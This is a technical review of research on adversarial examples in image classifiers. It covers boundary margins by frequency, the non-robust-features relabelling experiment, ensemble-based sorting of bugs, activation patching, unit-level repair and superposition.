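Measuring the distance from test images to the decision boundary doesn't explain why the boundary is close. One explanation is that the boundary is close in directions containing patterns that helped the network tell the training classes apart. Researchers can't settle this with natural photographs alone, because nobody has a full list of the patterns that predict the classes. If the margin is small in some direction, that direction may contain a predictive pattern that people have missed, or the cause may be the network's design or the training algorithm. To separate these causes, researchers make their own data, or change one property of real images and retrain the network.

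### Data with one predictive direction

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, built a training set of 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. In one direction, a point's position depends only on its class. The other 99 directions contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers rotated the set at random so that the predictive direction would not line up with any single input coordinate. They then trained a network with ten hidden layers, which classified every test point correctly.

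They then measured L2 margins for 1,000 points along chosen directions, using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change.

| Directions the attack may use | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictive direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| Three random noise directions | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
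| Three random directions out of all 100 | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The median margin is about five times larger in the noise directions than in the predictive one. (The published formula puts the classes at +5 and −5, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away. The measured 2.50 fits classes that are only 5 apart.)

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the network as approximately invariant to the noise, which slightly overstates its invariance. The noise in a typical point has a length of about 10, but for one point in twenty, a change less than half that long, made only in the noise directions, flips the decision. Some sensitivity is unavoidable because the noise in a finite training set correlates slightly with the class by chance. But a linear classifier trained on the same kind of data had a median margin of 38.3 in the noise directions, three times the deep network's.

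The last row of the table shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions contain, on average, 3% of the squared length of the predictive direction, so they mix predictive and noise directions and hide the contrast between the two. On real images, a researcher has to guess a set of directions that roughly matches the features.

### Margins by frequency

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small in the low-frequency bands and large in the high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, they were similar across the range, which suggests that the network uses features at every frequency. These differences disappeared when the researchers measured margins along random directions instead.

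The network's design could also explain why the margins are small at low frequencies. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The swap loses no information, so if the design alone determined the margins, the small margins would have stayed at low frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to high frequencies, although the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST but fell from 76.15% to 68.12% on ImageNet, where the researchers cut the training short.

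On CIFAR-10, they removed information instead of moving it, training a network on images blurred by keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequency components. The network's high-frequency margins became large, and in the highest band 95% of test images had a margin above 5. Accuracy on unmodified images fell only from 93.03% to 89.67%. The standard network scored 27.45% on the blurred images, because it has boundaries at high frequencies and removing the fine detail moved many images across them.

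These boundaries also move away and return as the training data change. One network, trained on a mixture of blurred images and images with only fine detail, scored 57.29% on the fine-detail images. After 30 more passes through the blurred images alone, its score on the fine-detail images fell to 10.01%, which is chance level, and its high-frequency margins had grown. Adding the fine-detail images back raised the score to 59.11% and brought the boundaries close again.

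Blurring removes all high-frequency variation, whether or not it predicts the class. The network may therefore have ignored fine detail because the training images had none, rather than because the detail no longer predicted the class. Giving each image the fine detail of another image chosen at random would keep the variation but remove its link to the class. The synthetic data separate the two explanations, because their noise directions still vary without predicting the class.

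### Predictive features that a network leaves unused

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues claim that deep networks create boundaries only along directions in which they identify predictive features. The frequency swap is good evidence that the training data largely determine where margins are small, because the network's architecture and training algorithm stayed the same. But a feature can be predictive without bringing the boundary close. A network trained on MNIST images without their lowest frequencies reached 98.71% accuracy, so the remaining fine detail predicts the digit very well. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST hardly use that detail, since they have large margins at high frequencies.

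Another synthetic data set tests which of two features a network uses. In one direction, clusters of the two classes alternate every 10 units, so a boundary could stay 5 units away from every point. In a second direction, a single straight cut separates the classes, which lie only a distance s on either side of it. When s was below 0.2, the network separated the alternating clusters. Once s passed 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight cut. The boundary was then only about half a unit from the points, although a margin of 5 was possible. Every network in this test reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy did not reveal the switch.

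Adversarial training may work partly through such switches. On CIFAR-10, the attacks used in training changed mostly low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small shifts of the training images keep the network from using some features that lie in unrelated directions. This is plausible, though the margins don't show which features the network dropped.

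The word "only" in their claim is too strong if predictive features must also work on new images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a network to distinguish black images from white ones. The pixel values were near −1 or +1, with a little random noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its decision on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to rely on the noise in individual images, which does not help classify new ones.

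### The relabelling experiment

The best-known account of adversarial examples, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), attributes the close boundary to patterns that help classify new images. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image within the budget to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

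Nobody can list these features for real images, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly:

1. Train a standard network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and make a small adversarial change so that the network assigns the image to that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unmodified ones with their correct labels.

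They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that always maps a class to the same wrong class.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network did far better than chance, even though none of its training labels had been chosen to be correct. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the adversarial changes contained patterns that predict the target class in real images.

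The version with fixed targets is the stronger evidence. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the changes to the images can also add traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target images, but 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target images. With fixed targets, the visible shape of a cat consistently predicts the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do badly on the original test set.

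Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images at ε = 4/255. The new networks scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used random targets, so traces of robust features may explain part of these scores.

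### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples change useful features, but others may not. Nakkiran built an attack that pushes one network towards a target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. The attack succeeded on the attacked CIFAR-10 network 98.6% of the time at ε = 8/255. Its images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

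The relabelling experiment failed with these images. A network trained on them scored 2.5% on the real test, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images made with PGD in the same set-up. It had learned the visible content instead, and it gave the shifted label to 75.9% of test images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that such examples exist, but that eliminating them would not remove the non-robust features or the vulnerability they cause.

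### Sorting examples with an ensemble

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimate how many of the examples found by an ordinary attack belong to each kind. They train four more networks with the same design and method but different random seeds, and average their outputs. Such networks tend to learn similar boundaries, so a change to a shared feature should affect all of them. If the ensemble's output hardly moves, they call the example an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network. Their score is:

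distance between the ensemble's outputs for the original and the changed image / average distance between its outputs for natural images of those two classes

The score uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and largest when they have no class in common. Suppose the ensemble's outputs for real cats and real dogs are 0.8 apart on average, and changing a cat so that the attacked network labels it "dog" moves the ensemble's output by 0.04. The score is then 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. A score of 1 would mean that the change moved the ensemble's output as far as the average distance between real cats and real dogs.

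The published shares cover only successful attacks, so comparing them directly between networks is misleading. The next table converts them to approximate shares of all CIFAR-10 test images. It counts failures with scores below 0.10 as bugs and all other failures as feature changes.

| Training | ε | Attack succeeds | Bugs among successes | Fail through a bug | Fail through a feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
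| Standard | 1/255 | 27.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 90.4% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 54.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 93.4% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 79.9% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 93.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 9.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 26.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 73.6% | 24.5% | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 86.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 83.4% |

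In the standard network, bugs are the majority of what PGD finds at 1/255 and almost absent at 8/255. They must still exist at 8/255, because the larger budget permits every change the smaller one does, but PGD usually changes a feature at that budget. The shares therefore describe what this attack found and do not measure how many blind spots the network has.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks resist bugs but break down once the perturbation budget is large enough to change predictive features. The second claim is well supported. They also measured the smallest change that alters the decision when the attack follows the ensemble's gradient, which steers it towards shared features. This change averaged about 3.3/255 for the standard network and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one.

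The evidence that these networks resist bugs is more mixed. At 5/255, bugs account for failures on 3.9% of test images, compared with 13.5% for the standard network. But at 16/255, twice the budget used in training, the figure rises to 18%. Resistance to bugs is clearer on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where bugs make up only 7.0% of successful attacks against the adversarially trained network at 16/255. Running Nakkiran's attack on these networks would be a more direct test, because it is designed to find bugs.

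### Whether a "bug" could be one network's private feature

The score doesn't count a pattern as a feature if the other networks don't use it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a case where this would be wrong. Its training images are handwritten threes and sevens with a mark added to two central pixels. The two pixels have opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens, so their product predicts the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can use the mark but a linear one can't, so attacks that changed the mark fooled only the quadratic classifier. An ensemble of linear classifiers would give these attacks a very low score, even though they change a perfect predictor.

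Crawford and colleagues reduce this risk by giving every network the same design and training, but networks with different seeds might still learn different features. If a fifth of seeds produce a certain feature, the chance that none of the four ensemble networks has it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance falls to 6% if half of seeds produce it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that attacks made on robust networks transfer better, and proposes that non-robust features are less universal than robust ones. If so, non-robust features are the most likely to be mistaken for bugs.

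Two checks by Crawford and colleagues, both using examples made with Nakkiran's method, suggest that this is not the main explanation. In the relabelling experiment with random targets, a new network trained on these examples reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary ones. If the changes had contained useful features that other networks happened to ignore, the new network should have learned them, since it had no better signal for predicting the labels.

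The second check was to apply the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had become insensitive to during training. A learned feature should usually survive such changes. About 86% of the bug-type examples returned to their original class, while 95% of ordinary ones kept the target class. However, low-scoring examples from an ordinary attack may be more mixed than examples designed to fool one network.

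The opposite error can also occur, where an example counts as a feature change without fooling any of the other networks. If the ensemble initially assigns all its probability to the original class and natural images of the two classes are as far apart as possible, moving 2% of the probability to the target class gives a score of 0.10, and moving 10% in every ensemble network gives 0.23. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum, and the exact share of each depends on the cutoff.

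Whether an adversarial example is classified as a bug also depends on how the ensemble was trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features useful under one training method, such as learning from labels, are not useful under others, such as learning by comparing images. Attacks also transfer poorly between models trained by these different methods. An ensemble trained by another method would probably classify many more examples as bugs.

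### Similar success rates, different repairs

The attack succeeds on 27.6% of images against the standard network at 1/255 and on 26.2% against the adversarially trained network at 8/255. Despite these similar rates, bugs cause nearly two thirds of the failures in the standard network and just over a third in the adversarially trained network.

The difference matters because some repairs work on only one kind of failure. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. At ε = 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. At most about 6% of test images then failed through a bug, compared with 18% before. But the smallest change needed to alter a feature stayed at about 3.3/255, and at 5/255 the network was as vulnerable as the standard one. The ensemble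 was also trained with SAM, so part of the drop in the bug share could be due to SAM networks resembling each other more closely.

Sorting the failures also helped explain a weakness in another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, which rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. Bugs made up less than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again.

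Non-robust features help classify ordinary images, so discouraging them lowers accuracy on those images. In Mouton and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.55% to 76.08%. It raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on versions of the same images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

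## Tracing a failure through layers and units

Researchers can know which features an attack changed without knowing where in the network the decision went wrong. To find out, they run the network on the clean image and the attacked one and record the activations, the numbers that the units pass on. The weights stay the same, so every difference in the activations comes from the change to the image. In convolutional networks, researchers usually compare whole feature maps, each a grid of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image.

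An adversarial image is almost identical to the original, so the activations they produce start out almost identical too. These activations must end up different enough to produce different decisions. Plotting the difference layer by layer shows how it grows.

### Eleven pandas classified as monkeys

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give an early example in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Working with members of a team that had won two competitions in attacking image classifiers, they built a visual tool for such comparisons. The network, ResNet-101, has 101 layers and classified 96.3% of clean images correctly and 0.9% of attacked ones.

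One of the experts chose an image of a panda that the network labelled as a guenon, a kind of monkey, after the attack, and added ten more panda images with the same error. The tool compared the clean and attacked runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity stayed close to 1 through the early layers, dropped sharply at one later layer, and then fell towards 0.

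At the layer with the sharp drop, the feature map that changed most responds to black patches shaped like a panda's ear. It was active for the clean images but not for the attacked ones. In the next layer, a map for panda faces also failed to respond, which explains why the network no longer classified the attacked images as pandas. To find out why it classified them as monkeys, the expert compared the attacked panda with real guenons and found a map for monkey faces that was strongly active in the top right corner of the picture, where a dark strip runs between two bright ones, much as on a guenon's face.

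A second network, VGG-16, labelled the same attacked panda image as a beagle, apparently because the panda's black ear activated a feature map for a beagle's black nose. VGG-16 had no clear layer at which the panda's activations began to resemble a beagle's.

These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them by restoring the ear map and checking whether the network predicted "panda" again. The failure may also start before the layer where the similarity drops. An attack can move a set of activations by 5% of its length, at right angles to its original direction, and still leave a similarity of 0.999. If later layers amplify that particular change, it may be enough to cause the wrong prediction even though the plot still looks flat at that layer.

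### Why the largest difference may not matter

The effect of a unit depends on how later layers use its activation. Suppose the logit gap between the correct class and its rival is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer, and is 0.8 for the clean image. The attack raises unit A by 10, but A has a weight of only −0.01, so the gap falls by 0.1. It lowers unit B by 0.5, and B has a weight of 2, so the gap falls by 1.0. The gap is now −0.3, so the decision is wrong. Restoring A to its clean value raises the gap only to −0.2, and the decision is still wrong. Restoring B instead raises the gap to 0.7 and corrects the decision, although B's activation changed only a twentieth as much as A's.

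The same problem occurs when researchers pick out the most active units in a single run. When Liu and colleagues ran ResNet-101 on a photograph of a sheepdog, the most active feature map they found responded to a ball. They therefore ranked maps by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the output would change without the map. This ranking excluded the ball map and kept the maps for the dog's head and ears. It also kept a map for white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the experts until they noticed that sheepdogs often have a white stripe between the eyes.

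### Activation patching

A direct test is to change an activation and see what happens to the decision. This is activation patching, and on an attacked image it has three steps:

1. Run the network on the clean image and save the activations.
2. Run it on the attacked image, but replace the activation of a chosen unit with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the output from there, and record the new logit gap.

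Researchers can test a unit's role in a failure by replacing its activation in the attacked run with its activation from the clean run. If the correct decision returns, restoring that unit is enough to undo the failure. They can also insert the attacked activation into the clean run to see whether it is enough to cause the failure.

Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose the clean gap is 1.5 and the attack changes two units, each of which lowers the gap by 1. The attacked gap is then −0.5. Restoring either unit's clean value in the attacked run raises the gap to 0.5 and corrects the decision, which suggests that both units are responsible. But inserting either unit's attacked value into the clean run lowers the gap only to 0.5 and leaves the decision correct, which suggests that neither is. Both results are accurate because the failure requires both changes. A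 researcher who patches in only one direction will miss this.

If each layer receives its input only from the layer before it, restoring a complete layer's clean activations always brings back the clean decision, because every later layer then receives the same input as in the clean run. Since this is true of every layer, patching complete layers can't locate the failure. The patch has to cover only part of a layer, such as one unit, one feature map or one direction in the space of activations. In a residual network, where each block adds something to a running total, a researcher can also restore only what one block adds.

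Patching units one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow in a large network. The gradient gives a faster estimate of every unit's effect at once, but it can be badly wrong. Say a later unit computes ReLU(a − 1), where a is 0.5 in the attacked run and 3 in the clean run. The slope at 0.5 is zero, so the estimated effect of restoring a is zero, but patching a to 3 raises the later unit's output from 0 to 2. Gradient estimates are therefore best used to choose which units to patch, though they may miss the important one.

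### Units that respond to lamps, wheels and faces

Before patching became common in this field, several groups tried to identify vulnerable units by what those units respond to. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied four layers of ResNet-152. For each feature map, they marked the parts of each image where the map's activation was in its top 5%. They measured sensitivity by how much these areas changed under a PGD attack, and also measured how well the marked areas of clean images overlapped with areas that people had labelled with a concept, such as "lamp" or "blue".

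In each layer, the 10 to 100 most sensitive maps matched human concepts better than the same number of maps chosen at random, with p-values below 0.05 in most of the comparisons. The link between sensitivity and matching human concepts was stronger in deeper layers. When an attack changed the network's prediction from table lamp to studio couch, the deepest of the four layers responded less to lamps and more to sofas. When an attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, the same layer responded less to aeroplanes and more to beaches, while a map for blue in an early layer hardly changed, since both sky and sea are blue.

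Much of this follows from the attack having worked. A network that now outputs "couch" must at some point have gained evidence for a couch and lost evidence for a lamp, and that change would naturally appear in a deep layer's maps for sofas and lamps. The result doesn't identify the earlier units that caused those maps to change.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closer to a causal test in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. They examined the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. PGD at ε = 8/255 changed the decision on all 8,200 images that the network had classified correctly. In this network, a pooling layer reduces each map to a single number, and the logits are weighted sums of these numbers. Each map's contribution to a logit is therefore its number multiplied by its weight,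 so the effect of patching a map can be calculated directly.

Li and colleagues ranked the maps by how much these contributions differed between clean and attacked images. When the attack made the network classify planes as cars, two maps were at opposite ends of the ranking. Map 476, which responds to the wheels of planes, stopped responding under attack. Map 214, which normally responds to the wheels of cars, began responding to the wheels of the plane. The two maps swapped roles when cars were classified as planes. In both cases, the network still responded to the wheels, but through the map that supports the wrong class.

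This is good evidence that the two maps helped change the decision, because only a weighted sum lies between them and the logits. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the logit gap the pair accounts for. Their ranking also uses class averages, so it may be wrong for an individual image.

Their other main example is weaker. When an attack turned cats into dogs, map 403 switched from the cat's face to its feet, but the map's weighted contribution barely changed. Li and colleagues interpret the switch as a way the attack misleads the network. But pooling discards the position of a response, so moving it from face to feet can't affect the decision unless the pooled number changes. Patching map 403 would probably have very little effect on the decision. The switch seems to be a side effect of changes in earlier layers, which this study did not examine.

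### Encoder or classifier head

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They treated its last layer as the head and everything before it as the encoder. The encoder turns an image into 512 numbers, and the head turns these numbers into ten logits.

To decide whether the encoder or the head caused an error, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fitted a linear map from the encoder's 512 numbers to the form CLIP uses, then classified the result by comparing it with CLIP's text descriptions of the ten classes. If this gave the right class, the encoder had kept the necessary information, so they attributed the error to the head. Otherwise, they attributed it to the encoder. They applied the test only to images that CLIP itself classified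 correctly.

Of 145 mistakes on clean images, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were head errors. Under PGD at ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, the network got every image wrong, and 93.27% of the failures were encoder errors.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of the network's weights with random values, so they knew where the damage was. They then counted how many of the resulting errors the method put in each category.

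| Damaged part | Classified as encoder errors | Classified as head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder, two units in each convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third residual block, with the block counted as encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Third residual block, with the block counted as head | 438 | 3,809 |

The method correctly located more than 90% of the errors when the damage was spread through the encoder or confined to the head. It failed when the damage was in a single encoder block, attributing 72% of the errors to the head. Hu and colleagues had hoped to locate faults layer by layer by moving the dividing line, but left this for future work.

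The 93% figure is also less informative than it seems, because almost any successful attack on this network would count as an encoder error. The head is one linear layer that correctly classifies 96.73% of clean test images, and an attack on the pixels can affect it only by changing the encoder's output. The figure therefore places the failure only somewhere before the last layer. The comparison with clean images is more useful, since it suggests that retraining the head might fix many ordinary mistakes but few adversarial ones.

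### Correct answers that survive inside the network

In the remaining roughly 7% of attacked images, CLIP's descriptions still identified the right class from the encoder's output, although the network's own head did not. An attack on the final decision only has to change what the last layer computes, so a separate classifier attached to an inner layer may still be right. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the early layers had hardly changed.

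This result does not show that a vote among classifiers at several layers would work as a defence. The attack did not target those classifiers, so the result shows only that it could succeed without changing their outputs. An attack that did target them might change them too. A fair evaluation would have to attack the whole system at once, as with the JPEG defence that Pintor and colleagues tested.

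### Patches that create impossible states

Patching combines activations from two runs and may create a combination that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one point in the disc and the second coordinate from another can land 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common ways of altering activations in language models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

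The unnatural part of a patched state is sometimes harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel it. In other cases, the patch changes the decision through a route that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that has three ReLU units and chooses class A if their sum is positive. Each class has two typical states, and the patch adds the average difference between A and B to each B state.

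| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns B into A in both cases. In case 1 it works entirely through unit 3, which is silent in every natural state, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues draw this conclusion about the patch in general, but in case 2 the change goes through unit 1, as it does for a natural A.

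One suggested safeguard is to move each patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In this example, it removes both changes of decision, including the one that used a normal route. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, and the network's sum for that average is zero, so it doesn't count as A. The safeguard can therefore remove real effects along with false ones.

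An unnatural patch can also have effects that stay hidden until something else changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra input that represents context. With the published weights, natural states switch to C only when the context value is above 1.25, but the patched state from case 1 switches at 0.75. Someone who tested the patch only at low context values would conclude that it only turns B into A.

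Grant and colleagues also trained an alignment between activations and concepts with a penalty on unnatural states. In an artificial ten-class task, the penalty lowered a measure of distance from the natural distribution, which fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the patches still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. They warn that smaller deviations reduce the risk of hidden routes but don't rule them out.

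The attack itself may push activations outside their natural range, and it may work through a unit that is silent on every clean image. Forcing a patched state back into the range of clean activations could then remove the failure the researcher is trying to explain. A better check is to look for units that are active in the patched run but inactive in both the clean and attacked runs. If the decision changes only when such a unit switches on, the patch has probably created the effect.

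### Repairing the units that differ

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares a network's runs on clean and attacked inputs, then repairs the network. It records each run as a graph, with the active units as nodes and the weights between them as connections. Across many clean and many attacked inputs, it compares how often and how strongly each unit is active. It also trains a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart, which reached 99% accuracy, and finds the units and connections that most influence this second network's answers.

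DeepProv then changes activations while the original network runs, without retraining it or altering its weights. If a unit is active only on attacked inputs, the system sets it to zero. It pulls other suspicious units towards their typical value on clean inputs. For example, if a unit's typical value is 2 and its current value is 6, a repair at half strength sets it to 4. (The published formula would push a value that is already too low even lower, which is presumably a misprint.)

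DeepProv scores each candidate repair by adding the change in accuracy on clean inputs to the average change in accuracy on attacked inputs. A repair that lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises average accuracy under attack by 30 points scores 25. DeepProv discards repairs that score zero or less, then adds the others one by one, starting with the best, and sets aside any that lower the combined score.

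Ben Hmida and colleagues tested five networks, whose accuracy on clean inputs before repair was:

| Task | Network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 81.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 87.94% |
| Malware detection, Cuckoo data | Fully connected | 95.48% |
| Malware detection, Ember data | Fully connected | 94.56% |

They report that repairing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, and that switching off one unit improved robustness by 20% in some cases. The image attacks used an ε limit of 0.3, which is common for MNIST but almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Larger changes to the image may make attacked activations easier to recognise.

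### What a successful repair says about location

If a repair restores correct decisions, the effect of those attacks must pass through the repaired units, or the repair must compensate for it there. The fault may still have started elsewhere. For example, the third layer might amplify a small, harmless disturbance into a harmful one, which DeepProv then corrects in the fifth. A repair in the fourth layer might have worked just as well, for the same reason that restoring any complete layer brings back the clean decision.

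The units may not be special even within their layer. Pulling activations towards typical clean values could filter out noise in general, wherever it is applied. A simple control is to repair the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layer. If that helps nearly as much, selecting the units has done little to locate the failure.

The repaired network also has to be tested against a new attack, because a repair can score well in DeepProv by neutralising a particular set of attacked inputs, and an attacker who knows about the repair can run PGD again. Setting units to zero or holding them near a fixed value may also weaken the gradient, so the checks for gradient masking apply here too. In earlier preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues found that switching off sensitive units linked to the attacker's target class improved robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. A defender would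 not normally know the target class in advance, so this result is more useful as a clue to the attack's path through the network than as a defence.

Planting faults in a network would test more directly whether a repair method can locate them. Because Hu and colleagues knew which weights they had damaged, they discovered that their method could separate the encoder from the head but could not find a single faulty block. A researcher could test DeepProv the same way by damaging a few units to make a network easier to attack, running the repair without specifying which units were damaged, and counting how many of them it selects.

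## Testing whether overlapping feature directions cause failures

Adversarial failures may come from how a whole layer stores what the network has learned, rather than from a few faulty units, as repairing individual units assumes. If a layer represents many patterns along overlapping directions, an attacker can cause an error through many small changes that add up, even when no single unit is faulty. Two recent studies argue that this overlap causes adversarial examples, and one suggests that it may be the main cause.

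### More features than dimensions

In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has units, which forces some of their directions to overlap.

The standard model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). A small network compresses a long list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

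h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants, called biases, that the network also learns. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with the directions +1 and −1. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is zero, then h is 0.8. With zero biases, the network reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and the second as ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, h is 0.2 and the network reconstructs them as 0.2 and 0, both wrong. Sparse features are rarely active together, so the network gains more from storing both than it loses.

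In general, if every direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature i before the ReLU is

xᵢ + (sum over every other feature j of xⱼ × overlap of i and j) + bᵢ

The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The middle term is called interference.

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. On an ordinary input, perhaps three of them are active at 0.5, which adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the target's reading. A bias of −0.2 suppresses this. An attacker who shifts all 100 features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which leaves a reading of 0.3 after the bias, even though the target feature is absent.

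How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on the norm. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, an attacker who also shifts the target feature can move its reading by 0.55, 11 times the 0.05 possible without overlap. Under the L2 norm, the 100 shifts have a combined length of 0.5. A shift of that length in the target feature alone would move its reading by 0.5, while the best combination of that shift and the other 100 moves it by 0.71. The overlap therefore makes the network only 1.4 times as vulnerable under this norm.

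### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers four lines of evidence. The first is a theoretical argument that uses superposition to explain six known facts about adversarial examples. For example, adversarial changes may look like noise because they alter many unrelated features that happen to overlap the target. Adversarial training may lower ordinary accuracy because a network with less superposition can store fewer features. These explanations are reasonable, but they don't test the superposition hypothesis because researchers already knew all six facts.

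The second line of evidence comes from 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis varied the share of inputs on which each feature is active, from 100% down to 10%, because networks store more features when each one is active less often. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of hidden units. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the sum, and 60 stored features would give 60/20 = 3.

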